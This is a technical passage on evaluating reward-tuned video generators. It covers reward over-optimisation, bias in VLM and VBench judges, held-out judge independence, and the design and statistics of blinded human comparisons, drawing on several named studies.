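But a training judge and VBench's predictors do not always agree. Aesthetic quality fell when Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL as the judge for the larger Wan2.1. In their DanceGRPO test on the smaller Wan2.1, the LAION score rose slightly (from 5.224 to 5.246) while VideoReward's visual-quality score fell.

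Before tuning, evaluators can check whether the training judge and VBench's predictors give high scores to the same clips. They generate several clips per prompt with the base model, score them with the judge and the predictors, and calculate the correlation within each prompt. If the judge and the aesthetic predictor rank the clips almost identically, a later rise in the aesthetic score adds little information beyond the judge's score.

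### Extra content and familiar prompts

None of VBench's dimensions measures whether unrequested content became more common. For the prompt "a bench", the object score is the share of frames in which the detector finds a bench. If tuning adds a smiling person to every clip, this score stays the same as long as the bench remains visible. The paired counts described earlier would show the change.

Extra content can even raise the quality scores. VBench has separate prompt sets for eight kinds of content, and food almost always received the highest aesthetic scores, as it did in a set of real videos. If a tuned model adds a bowl of fruit whenever the prompt mentions a table, the average aesthetic score could rise even if the model renders tables and fruit no better than before.

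Judges may prefer some subjects to others. Li and colleagues grouped about 2,000 real stock videos by subject and scored them with two judges. VideoReward's scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) as high as 55.84, compared with 3.4 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They interpret this as a bias towards certain content, assuming that stock videos of different subjects are about equally good. But the lower figure doesn't by itself show that Qwen2.5-VL is the better judge, because a model that gave every video nearly the same score would also have a low coefficient.

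VBench's prompts are fixed and public, and many follow a simple pattern. The human-action set combines "a person is" with each of 100 actions, and the object set uses 79 everyday object classes. Developers could train on these prompts or close variants, and any gains might not carry over to the prompts users write. Evaluators can check this by writing new prompts that follow the same pattern. If the tuned model gains two points on the public prompts but only half a point on the new ones, most of the gain is specific to the public prompts.

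Developers who never train on VBench's prompts can still overfit to it by choosing the checkpoint with the highest score. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, but random variation gives their VBench totals a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest total will be about 0.56 points above the average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new seeds and prompts removes this inflation.

### How well the scores agree with people

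Huang and colleagues compared the scores on each dimension with people's choices between pairs of clips and report high correlations for every dimension. Each correlation rests on only four generators, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match people's ranking exactly one time in 24. The annotators judged one dimension at a time and were told to ignore the rest, so the study supports the separate scores but doesn't test the weights used to combine them into a total.

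VBench uses ViCLIP similarity to score camera movement and other temporal styles. In a later comparison by Sun and colleagues, ViCLIP similarity agreed poorly with people's judgements of the direction an object moves, which suggests that VBench's temporal-style score may be a poor check on camera work.

Comparisons of complete systems have been more favourable. In Li and colleagues' user study, 65 people each compared 20 pairs of clips from Wan2.1 and the version tuned with TaRoS. They rated the tuned version's visual quality higher in 51.8% of cases and lower in 16.9%, and its motion higher in 47.6% and lower in 18.9%. The tuned versions also scored higher on VBench, but a difference of a point or less in the total score doesn't show how large a difference people will notice.

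In *DOLLAR*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) distilled a slow video generator into a student that needs only four denoising steps, and tuned it with image reward models such as HPSv2. The student scored 82.57 on VBench, higher than its teacher, and the paper reports that human evaluations also favoured the student over the teacher with 50 steps.

This agreement does not show what caused the improvement, because the student differed from its teacher in both distillation and reward tuning. The supplement to *DOLLAR* notes that clips from the model tuned with HPSv2 could differ substantially from the training videos in lighting, colour and aesthetic quality. That change in style may have affected both VBench's aesthetic score and the human evaluators' judgements.

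### When the benchmark becomes a reward

A benchmark used as a reward no longer provides independent evidence of improvement. The *DOLLAR* supplement lists VBench's seven quality scores and nine semantic scores among the metrics its method could optimise, and GigaVideo-1 tunes on feedback for 17 of VBench-2.0's dimensions. A higher score on those dimensions then shows that the optimisation worked, but the score would also rise if the generator had learned to exploit the measuring tools.

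The same applies when developers use only part of a benchmark. If they used the LAION predictor as a reward or to help select the tuned model's training clips, the aesthetic dimension and the total that includes it are no longer independent. The object detector's scores may still be informative if the developers did not use them or the benchmark's prompts during tuning. A useful report would list all the dimensions, including dynamic degree, and state which scores, tools and prompts the developers used in training, data filtering or checkpoint selection.

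## Does a judge that took no part in training agree?

If a tuned model's clips are better, a held-out judge should usually score them higher too. If the generator has only learned to exploit a flaw in the training judge, a held-out judge without that flaw should not score them higher. Evaluators score the same checkpoints with both judges and compare how the scores change over training. When the held-out judge's score flattens or falls while the training judge's score keeps rising, the generator is probably over-optimised.

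### Reading the two curves

The method comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and a and b are fitted constants. The gold score was correct by definition in that experiment, but a held-out video judge is another imperfect model, so its curve is weaker evidence.

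Even without reward hacking, the held-out score usually rises more slowly than the training judge's score from the start. Suppose the two judges' scores for the base model's clips follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6 within each prompt. Choosing the best of five clips with the training judge raises that judge's average score by about 1.16 standard deviations. The expected rise in the held-out score is 0.6 × 1.16, or about 0.70 standard deviations. The ideal tuning formula gives the same ratio, so the correlation on base clips predicts the expected held-out curve.

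The next table uses invented scores to compare that prediction with a measured curve. All values are gains over the base model, in standard deviations of the base clips' scores.

| Training step | Training judge | Held-out judge, predicted | Held-out judge, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 1.32 | 0.10 |

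Up to step 500, the held-out judge's score rises about as much as one could expect. After that, the training judge's score more than doubles, while the held-out judge's score loses most of its gain.

### Four rewards in long training runs

In *Diffusion-DRF*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on video. They tuned the smaller version of Wan2.1 by backpropagation against four different rewards and tracked the total VBench-2.0 score during training. Two of the rewards were PickScore and VideoReward. For the third, they asked a general-purpose VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only whether the video matched the prompt, and used the log-probability of the answer as the reward.

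The fourth reward, Diffusion-DRF, uses the same VLM but asks separate questions about the clip's match with the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality. For questions about physics and visual quality, the VLM also receives a real video with the same caption for comparison. Each question has a stored answer and a short explanation, and training changes the generator so that the VLM is more likely to produce that answer and explanation for the generated clip. The training set had 5,077 captioned videos and about 24,000 questions.

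With PickScore, the VBench-2.0 total soon fell well below the base model's. With VideoReward, it rose to a peak at step 500 and then gradually declined. The total also rose early and then declined with the single-question critic. With Diffusion-DRF, it peaked at step 1,500 and stayed above the base model's until about step 3,000, but then collapsed too. Asking more questions seems to have delayed the failure but not prevented it.

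Wang and colleagues attribute the declines to reward hacking. A falling benchmark score supports this only if the training judge's score was still rising. If both fell, the training may have become unstable.

The table shows the best checkpoint from each run.

| Reward | Total | Creativity | Diversity | Controllability | Human fidelity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.99 | 53.79 | 58.6 | 26.59 | 80.65 | 48.40 |
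| PickScore | 49.62 | 35.97 | 29.5 | 23.88 | 81.89 | 51.13 |
| VideoReward | 53.55 | 49.64 | 52.4 | 26.32 | 81.43 | 54.26 |
| Single-question critic | 53.70 | 52.70 | not reported | 26.64 | 78.55 | 55.61 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 54.58 | 64.4 | 27.98 | 80.51 | 56.85 |

Most of PickScore's 3.4-point fall in total score comes from lost diversity. The total is the average of five category scores, and diversity makes up half of one of them, creativity, so a 29.1-point drop in diversity lowers the total by about 2.9 points. A held-out judge that scores clips one at a time would not detect this loss, as happened with VideoReward in Kim and colleagues' RefMix experiment.

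The single-prompt test shows what over-optimisation can look like. Wang and colleagues tuned the generator for 100 steps on a single prompt that asked for a pink bowl and red tomatoes. The base model had failed to make the bowl pink. After tuning against VideoReward, the tomatoes were missing and the whole clip had a different style. With PickScore, the bowl was still wrong and the arms were distorted. Diffusion-DRF gave the most faithful clip. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each failure occurs.

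### Which changes helped Diffusion-DRF?

Diffusion-DRF and the single-question critic use the same frozen VLM, so the choice of VLM can't explain the difference between them. The number of questions doesn't fully explain it either. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions about whether the video matched the prompt, the total fell to 52.15, below the base model's, and human fidelity fell from 80.65 to 74.88. With the full set of questions, the total was 53.15 without real videos and 53.06 with real videos from unrelated captions. Removing the explanations gave 53.30. Most of the improvement therefore depended on having both matching real videos and explanations.

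Three runs of Diffusion-DRF with different seeds had totals of 55.38, 55.72 and 55.22, a standard deviation of 0.26. Its 1.8-point lead over VideoReward is much larger than this variation, although VideoReward was run only once.

The lead over the base model is harder to interpret. The score for materials, which covers processes such as mixing colours and burning, rose from 36.23 to 75.82. Materials is one of four physics dimensions, and if they count equally, this rise accounts for about 2.0 points of the 2.4-point gain in the total. But every tuned model in the comparison scored at least 65 on materials, even the one tuned against PickScore, which rates single frames and so cannot measure change over time. Much of the rise may therefore come from something the tuning runs had in common, or from an unusually low measurement for the base model.

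### How independent is VBench-2.0 from a VLM critic?

At least 11 of the 18 dimensions in *VBench-2.0* depend on a VLM's answers or descriptions, and Diffusion-DRF also trains the generator by asking a VLM questions. A generator that learns to make clips that readily get a "yes" from VLMs could therefore improve more on the benchmark than for viewers.

Wang and colleagues point out that VBench-2.0 does not use their critic. They also used VideoReward to compare the tuned and base models. The tuned model won 53.3% of comparisons and the base model won 35.7%. But VideoReward is built on Qwen2-VL, an earlier model from the same family as the critic.

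Five VBench-2.0 dimensions use specialised tools instead of a VLM, and they provide modest positive evidence for Diffusion-DRF. Camera movement rose from 20.68 to 24.69 and diversity from 58.6 to 64.4, while human fidelity, which includes the identity and body scores, barely changed.

A human study gives some independent support for the claim that prompt adherence improved. Sixteen annotators compared 600 pairs of clips for how well they matched the prompt, without knowing which model had made which clip. They preferred the tuned model in 29% of comparisons and the base model in 17%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, they favoured the tuned model 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 56% to 70%), close to VideoReward's 60%. The annotators did not rate style or variety.

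### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

In the golden-hour example, tuning raised the share of golden clips from 20% to 65%. If a held-out judge scores golden clips half a point higher than other clips, its average score rises by 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.23 points, even though neither kind of clip has improved. The two judges agree because both give higher scores to golden light.

If the training judge and the held-out judge share a preference, they may have acquired it from the same underlying vision-language model or from similar human choices. The table lists the backbone, the pretrained model that developers fine-tuned, for five common judges. VideoScore2 writes out its reasoning before scoring a clip, and UnifiedReward handles both images and video.

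| Judge | Backbone | Human data used in training |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | Comparisons of clips from 12 generators |
| VideoScore2 | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Scores for generated clips |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | Comparisons of images |
| UnifiedReward (first version) | LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | Several existing image and video datasets combined |
| VisionReward (video version) | CogVLM2-Video | Yes-or-no checklists about generated clips |

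Three of the five build directly on Qwen's vision-language models, and LLaVA-OneVision contains a Qwen language model. If VideoReward is the training judge, VisionReward therefore looks more independent than HPSv3, at least by backbone.

Judges trained on different data can still have similar preferences. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that its judge matched people's choices on 72.8% of pairs in PickScore's test set and 85.4% in the test set for HPSv2's data. This accuracy is useful in a general-purpose judge, but it means that HPSv3 partly reproduces the preferences that a generator tuned against PickScore has already been trained to satisfy, including any bias towards attractive faces.

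Two judges can also miss the same frames. VideoReward samples two frames per second, and Diffusion-DRF's critic receives 10 of the 49 frames in each clip, so both can miss a flicker that lasts one frame. Evaluators can reduce this overlap by giving the held-out judge every frame or by starting its sampling at a different point in the clip. When Wang and colleagues trained with Diffusion-DRF's critic receiving two frames instead of ten, the tuned model's total score dropped from 55.38 to 50.83, below the base model's.

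### Comparing judges with different scales

In *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how differently VLMs use a scoring scale. They tested 16 VLMs from eight families on videos that people had rated from 1 to 5 for physical plausibility. Each VLM first described the errors it saw in 200 videos. Another language model turned these descriptions into a list of error types and revised the list to make the scores agree better with people's ratings. Each VLM then scored 100 new videos from 0 to 5 for the severity of each type of error.

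The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.24 with a fixed list for all judges to 0.32 with the tailored lists. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, reached 0.48, and the worst, GLM-4.6V, reached 0.14. All 16 judges gave higher error scores to the videos people had rated worst (1) than to those people had rated best (5).

The judges differed widely in their average error score. Those with higher averages also tended to show a wider gap between the best and worst videos. But a judge's average did not predict its agreement with people. Among the eight judges with the lowest averages, correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. (Cao and colleagues call these eight "strict", although a strict judge would normally give higher error scores.) Some of the difference in averages may arise because each judge scored different types of error.

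A gain in a judge's average score means little without the spread of that judge's scores. Suppose tuning raises the training judge's average from 2.0 to 2.6 and the held-out judge's from 3.9 to 4.0. If the standard deviation across the base model's clips is 1.0 for the training judge and 0.15 for the held-out judge, the gains are 0.6 and 0.67 standard deviations, so the held-out judge's gain is slightly larger. Evaluators can also count how often each judge scores the tuned clip above the base clip for the same prompt, which doesn't depend on the judge's scale.

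A flat held-out curve may also mean that the judge gives nearly every clip the same score. Cao and colleagues excluded two VLMs for this reason. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave every clip an error score of zero, and InternVL3-8B reported no errors in any video. Before using a held-out judge, evaluators should confirm that it gives lower scores to clips with obvious faults of the kind they want to detect.

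Using more judges does not help with a weakness they share. Of the 16 revised lists, 15 covered momentum, but only two covered buoyancy and two surface tension. A panel of these VLMs could agree that a tuned model's videos are more realistic and miss that the water in them no longer behaves realistically.

### Testing whether two judges are independent

Two good judges should give similar scores, because both respond to quality. A high correlation between their scores therefore does not show that they share a bias. The more informative test is whether they make the same errors, which requires human ratings of the same clips. If A and B are the judges' scores and H is the average human rating, the partial correlation is

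ρ_AB·H = (ρ_AB − ρ_AH·ρ_BH) / √((1 − ρ_AH²)(1 − ρ_BH²)).

Suppose each judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6. If the judges had only human-rated quality in common, their scores would correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the actual correlation is 0.70, the partial correlation controlling for human ratings is (0.70 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.53, so the judges have a good deal in common that the human ratings don't explain.

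Some of that may still be real quality, because ratings from a few people are noisy. Averaging ratings from more people per clip reduces the noise. The test also needs clips from the tuned model, because two judges may make unrelated errors on the base model's clips but the same error on the new style that tuning produced.

Evaluators can run the same single-property audit on both judges to find out which preferences they share. If warming the colours raises both scores, the judges' agreement is not evidence that a warmer generator has improved. If it raises only the training judge's score, the held-out judge is a useful check on colour warmth.

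A different kind of model is a better check on a VLM judge than a second VLM. An optical-flow model's measure of movement doesn't depend on how attractive the faces are, and a face-recognition network doesn't give golden light a higher score for being beautiful. These tools have other faults, such as the high consistency scores for still clips described earlier, but they are less likely to share those of a VLM judge.

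### Judges designed to resist hacking

Developers can try to train a judge that is harder to exploit, instead of detecting over-optimisation afterwards. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) first had annotators mark each video as a pass or a fail for physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match with the prompt. In a test with five annotators, this gave more consistent labels than choosing between two videos (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

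The judge learns from pairs of videos. If one passed and the other failed, training raises the score of the one that passed. If both passed, training treats the pair as a tie and penalises any gap between their scores. An ordinary Bradley–Terry judge has no such penalty, so it can give a few acceptable videos very high scores because of an irrelevant feature.

Suppose a GRPO group has eight clips. Four are bad and score −2, three are good and score 2, and the last is equally good but scores 6 because it looks glossy. The glossy clip's advantage is about 2.0, compared with 0.5 for each of the other good clips, so training pushes the generator mainly towards gloss. Without the extra score for gloss, all four good clips would score 2 and each would have an advantage of 1.

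Lian and colleagues tuned the generator HunyuanVideo with GRPO against several judges. The table gives each judge's accuracy and two scores for the tuned generator.

| Training judge | Judge's accuracy (%) | VideoReward motion score | VBench-2.0 human fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | −0.098 | 0.843 |
| VideoReward's motion score | – | 0.161 | 0.870 |
| SoliReward, no ties | 77.63 | 0.172 | 0.869 |
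| SoliReward, all ties | 77.78 | 0.069 | 0.870 |
| SoliReward, ties between passes only | 78.27 | 0.330 | 0.900 |

The three SoliReward judges have almost the same accuracy, yet the generators tuned against them differ clearly on both held-out measures. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will behave under optimisation. Treating two failed videos as a tie did not help, probably because one can be much worse than the other.

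VideoReward's motion score is held-out evidence only for the SoliReward runs, because the other generator was tuned directly against it. Oddly, that generator gained less on the score than the one tuned against the best SoliReward judge. The direct run may not have gone far enough to over-optimise, so the comparison is weak evidence of which judge would better resist over-optimisation in a long run.

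The gain in human fidelity may also partly reflect reduced movement. Videos tuned against the best judge scored 0.860 for identity, compared with 0.786 for the judge trained without ties, while the score for correct anatomy hardly differed (0.916 and 0.915). Identity measures how similar a face stays from frame to frame, which is easier if the person moves less. VideoReward's motion score should penalise a nearly still clip, but a direct measure of movement would settle the question. The paper also reports no human ratings of the tuned videos, so its held-out evidence favours the new judge but doesn't show that people would prefer the videos tuned against it.

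Lian and colleagues also tested existing judges on whether videos from newer generators matched their prompts. UnifiedReward was right on only 10.6% of pairs and VisionReward on 22.2%, largely because they often gave both videos the same score. Such coarse scores make them poor held-out judges of small changes between checkpoints, even if their preferences are independent of the training judge's.

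### Using up a held-out judge

A held-out judge loses its independence once developers use it to make decisions. Suppose they train 30 versions of a generator and release the one that a held-out judge scores highest. This is best-of-N selection applied to generators instead of clips. If the judge gives higher scores to clips with golden light, the released version will tend to produce more of it, even though no training run used that judge's score.

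Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest VBench-2.0 total for each method. They also used this benchmark to compare numbers of frames and sets of questions, and their final method uses the highest-scoring option of each. The final totals therefore probably somewhat overestimate held-out performance, but the curves are still useful because they show the whole course of training.

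A judge used to choose a version of the model will favour that version again, even when rescoring it on new prompts and seeds, as suggested for VBench. Developers can avoid this by using one held-out judge to choose checkpoints and settings, and a second, with a different backbone and training data, to score the final model once. If they then change the training because of the second judge's score, they will need a third judge to score the new model.

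## What do blinded human comparisons settle?

A blinded comparison records what people choose, which a held-out judge can only estimate. Raters watch a clip from the base model and one from the tuned model, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. The result shows what these raters preferred, for these prompts and under these viewing conditions, but not why.

### Setting up a fair comparison

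Both clips come from the same prompt and play side by side in the same format. A difference in size could give a model away, so *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) set all videos to the same height in its rating interface. Researchers also randomise which clip goes on the left for each pair, because some raters favour one side. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), which compares systems that rewrite prompts, did this with 60 trained raters. Its comparisons included videos made from the original prompt. A study of drift needs the equivalent baseline, videos from the base model.

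Raters need a way to say that neither clip is better, since a forced choice between two equally good clips adds a random vote. But a plain "tie" does not distinguish two good clips from two bad ones. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video with sound, gives the example of two models that both render written text as gibberish. Raters may call it a tie, and the failure disappears from the results. The benchmark's raters therefore graded the text in each video separately as good, OK or poor. They compared videos side by side only for qualities that are easier to judge that way, such as how natural a voice sounds. The prompt-rewriting study offered "both good" and "both bad" as answers instead.

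Some pairs should show the same clip twice. A rater who often picks a winner in these pairs is guessing or favouring one side. When Li and colleagues checked the edits in IsoVRBench, they included 64 such pairs, and the raters marked all of them as ties.

Asking about picture quality, motion and prompt adherence separately helps explain a preference, although one property can still influence ratings of another. In the IsoVRBench checks, raters compared original clips with versions whose motion a generator had partly redrawn. When asked about visual quality, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they saw only single frames from corresponding clips, they preferred the original in none of 17 pairs. The odd movement apparently lowered their opinion of the picture. Evaluators can therefore show raters still frames when asking about colour or sharpness.

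Evaluators should also fix the prompts before anyone sees the clips, because choosing them afterwards makes it easy to favour one model, even unintentionally. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) excluded one of its 100 prompts before collecting any votes.

The raters should have no stake in the result and no part in training the judge. *Reward Lightning* (2026), another study of fast generation, used five experts who had not annotated its training data. Annotators who helped train a judge are likely to share its preferences, so their votes would be a weaker check on it.

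### Agreement and sample size

Two people who choose at random between two clips still agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose raters agree on 63.3% of pairs and one model receives 56.25% of the votes. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.5625² + 0.4375², or 50.8%, so κ is about 0.26. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A low value does not necessarily mean careless raters, because people with different tastes will disagree about two equally good clips. A high value does not show that the preferred clips are better made either, since raters may all like the same colours.

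The number of votes needed depends mostly on how small a difference the study should detect. If the true win rate is p, the number of independent decisions needed is about

n = (1.96·0.5 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

This gives 80% power, meaning that four out of five such studies would find a difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| True win rate | Independent decisions needed |
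|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

These figures exclude ties. If 40% of votes are ties, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,300 votes instead of 780. Several votes on the same pair of clips also provide less information than the same number of votes on different pairs. With m votes per pair, the total needed rises by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)κ. For three votes per pair and a κ of 0.26, this factor is 1.52, so the study needs nearly 1,200 votes on about 400 pairs.

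Many published comparisons are much smaller. In *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation*, the new method had 33 wins, 21 ties and 25 losses against one competitor, a 55.1% share if each tie counts as half a win. Even if all 79 votes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 64%, so the competitor could be equally good or slightly better. Against another competitor, the method had 45 wins, 14 ties and 23 losses. Its share was 63.4%, with an interval of about 54% to 73%, which is much better evidence of a preference.

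Majority voting can make a small preference look larger. *Reward Lightning* counted a win only if at least three of its five raters agreed, and a second panel settled the unresolved cases. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring the tuned clip, the majority will prefer it in 68% of comparisons. A majority win rate is therefore not comparable with a share of individual votes, and a useful report would give both.

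### Higher scores, worse videos

Ye and colleagues, whose Cosmos2.5 experiments supplied the first example of reward hacking above, ran the largest blinded human comparison of video generators tuned against a judge. Fifteen researchers cast about 9,600 votes in side-by-side comparisons with random order, hidden model names and an option to tie. They saw no results until they had finished voting.

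The study introduced data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) and compared it with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. DDRL replaces the usual KL penalty with the forward divergence described earlier. This is a denoising loss, calculated here on the real videos used to fine-tune the base model.

Ye and colleagues used versions of Cosmos2.5 with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. In some runs, the reward was the average of VideoReward's three scores. In others, it was the average of five VBench scores: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. The second reward left out dynamic degree, so nothing in it directly discouraged still clips. Half the training data was for generating video from text alone and half for generating it from text and a starting image. The test used 1,044 prompts about people, industry, robotics, driving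 and other subjects, and the clips were just under six seconds long.

In the first comparison, each method trained for 256 iterations from the same base model. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward, but voters preferred the base model's videos to theirs. DDRL also raised the reward, and voters preferred its videos to the base model's. The higher scores of the first two methods therefore did not reflect something people wanted from these clips. DanceGRPO's clips were highly colourful and stylised, so their loss to the base model also shows that a striking look doesn't always win.

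### How to read the votes from shorter runs

To give the older methods a fairer chance, Ye and colleagues then reduced the training to 128 iterations and averaged the weights over recent steps. They used over 15% of their computing time to find good settings for these methods, and lowered the learning rate for the 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of votes each model won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost. T2V means video from text alone, and I2V means video from text and a starting image.

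| | VideoReward, T2V | VideoReward, I2V | VBench, T2V | VBench, I2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Base model | −22.9 | −4.2 | −8.9 | −15.7 |
| DanceGRPO | −10.5 | −6.4 | −6.9 | −8.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | −6.7 | −13.0 | −4.2 | −9.6 |
| **14 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Base model | −8.4 | −12.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| DanceGRPO | −4.9 | −5.9 | −3.1 | −4.2 |
| Flow-GRPO | −6.7 | −11.6 | −7.3 | −5.4 |

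Every figure is negative, so DDRL won more votes than it lost in all 24 comparisons. These votes don't compare DanceGRPO with the base model directly, so DanceGRPO's negative figures don't mean that voters preferred the base model. DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by less than the base model did in seven of the eight settings, and Flow-GRPO did so in five. DanceGRPO may therefore have been a modest improvement on the base model at 128 iterations.

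Ye and colleagues mark a result as probable reward hacking when a method has a higher reward than DDRL but fewer votes. In the first column, for example, DanceGRPO with the smaller model reached a reward of 0.715, compared with 0.604 for DDRL and 0.408 for the base model. Such a result shows that two tuned models rank differently by reward than by votes. It is weaker evidence of hacking than the 256-iteration result, where voters preferred the untuned model.

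Chance could also explain many of the differences within the table. If the votes were divided evenly among the figures, each figure rests on about 400 votes. If 42% of those were ties, as in the paper's example of how to calculate the margin, the standard error would be about 3.6 percentage points, and any figure between −7 and 0 could be due to chance. Two figures would need to differ by about 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the smaller model in the first column, both older methods differ from the base model by that much, but no other such difference in the table is as large.

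One of those differences is hard to explain. Flow-GRPO had the same average reward as the base model in that setting (0.408), but it lost to DDRL by 6.7 points, while the base model lost by 22.9. Flow-GRPO may have improved the videos in a way that VideoReward does not measure, or the two sets of voters may have had different standards. A direct vote between Flow-GRPO and the base model would have helped decide between these explanations.

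About half of the 15 voters were authors of the paper. They didn't know which method had made each clip, but people who have watched hundreds of DanceGRPO's outputs may recognise its colours. Publishing the authors' votes separately from the others' would show whether this affected the results. Evaluators can also ask voters to guess which method made each clip. If the voters are right well over half the time, the blinding has failed.

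### Warning signs in the reward

In the DanceGRPO runs, the average reward hid a fall in text alignment. Ye and colleagues' breakdown of VideoReward's scores for the smaller model shows that motion and visual quality rose while text alignment fell. The published chart puts the fall at 16% for text-to-video and 28% for image-to-video, but the paper's detailed results give smaller falls, from 1.69 to 1.50 (11%) and from 1.57 to 1.46 (7%). These percentages mean little because VideoReward's scale has no natural zero. The direction is more reliable, since text alignment also fell in both settings with the larger model. With DDRL, all three scores rose for both models in both settings.

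Large human votes are too laborious to run at every checkpoint, so Ye and colleagues suggest signs to watch for during training. They found that when the tuned model's denoising loss rises by more than 10%, its videos are mostly hacked. A steep rise in the reward or a sharp fall in its standard deviation may also be a warning. They describe these as potential signals and say they have not found a reliable automatic test.

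The standard deviation of the reward would not have revealed the fall in text alignment, because the published figure for text-to-video rose from 0.520 to 0.683 in the DanceGRPO run with the smaller model. The logged KL divergence is also unreliable, since the noisy textures described earlier appeared in a run where the divergence was stable and β was 0.1, ten times the value in the main comparison. The clearest warning in this case was a falling sub-score, which can be measured without human votes.

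### The same test on images

Ye and colleagues also tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write requested text correctly. The reward was how accurately text-recognition software could read the words. DDRL used images from the base model instead of real data, so this experiment also tested whether the base model's output could limit the drift. The table compares checkpoints with similar text accuracy. ImageReward, PickScore and CLIPScore were not used in training.

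| | Text accuracy (%) | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore | Vote margin against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.6 | 1.13 | 0.865 | 0.321 | no vote |
| DanceGRPO | 84.6 | 0.80 | 0.837 | 0.309 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 1.03 | 0.855 | 0.313 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 82.3 | 1.14 | 0.865 | 0.320 | – |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO tended to produce simplified pictures with large captions in the centre. These captions are easier to read but displace the surrounding scene. The three outside scores rank the tuned models in the same order as the human votes, so checking held-out judges would have revealed the problem here.

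This drift was easy to see, and there was no reason to expect the held-out models to favour large captions. Agreement would be less informative if tuning had added a look that CLIP-based models tend to score highly and people tend to like. Again, nobody voted on the base model, so the results don't show whether people preferred any of the tuned models to it.

### Three tuned generators, two rankings

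A smaller vote tested reward models made with IsoVRBench's controlled edits. Li and colleagues trained one, IsoVRM-Q2, on 160,000 pairs of clips without human preference labels. They made another, IsoVRM-VR, by training VideoReward further on the same pairs. They then used GRPO to tune three copies of the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, one each against IsoVRM-Q2, IsoVRM-VR and the original VideoReward.

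Raters compared the three tuned generators after 300 training steps, using 80 held-out prompts and without knowing which generator had made each clip. Three pairings per prompt gave 240 comparisons, and Li and colleagues collected three complete sets of votes. The generator tuned against IsoVRM-Q2 won 55.4% of its comparisons, the one tuned against IsoVRM-VR won 51.2%, and the one tuned against VideoReward won 43.3%.

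The next table gives the results for each pairing. The last two columns show how far the win rate is from 50%, first treating all 240 votes as independent, then applying the correction for three votes on each pair of clips.

| Pairing (reward models) | Win rate of the first (%) | κ | Standard errors from 50% | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoVRM-Q2 against VideoReward | 56.2 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
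| IsoVRM-VR against VideoReward | 57.1 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 against IsoVRM-VR | 54.6 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

For the first pairing, the standard error under equal preference is 0.5/√240, or 3.2 percentage points, so a lead of 6.2 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. After the correction, the 240 votes are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the lead falls to 1.6 standard errors. No single pairing is conclusive, although the VideoReward generator lost to both of the others. A study of this size would usually detect a true win rate of 61% or more but would often miss one of 55%.

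Despite the low kappas, the raters' choices within each set of three were almost always consistent. Only 5 of 240 sets formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the raters had chosen at random, a quarter of the sets would have done so. The rankings often differed from one set to the next, however. More votes from people with varied tastes would give a better estimate of the average preference, but would not make people agree.

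The human ranking also differs from the VBench-2.0 ranking. The benchmark's total is the average of its 18 dimensions, including multi-view consistency. The last column shows the average without that dimension.

| Reward model used in tuning | Human win frequency (%) | VBench-2.0 total | Without multi-view consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | not tested | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| VideoReward | 43.3 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
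| IsoVRM-Q2 | 55.4 | 49.8 | 48.6 |
| IsoVRM-VR | 51.2 | 51.5 | 50.4 |

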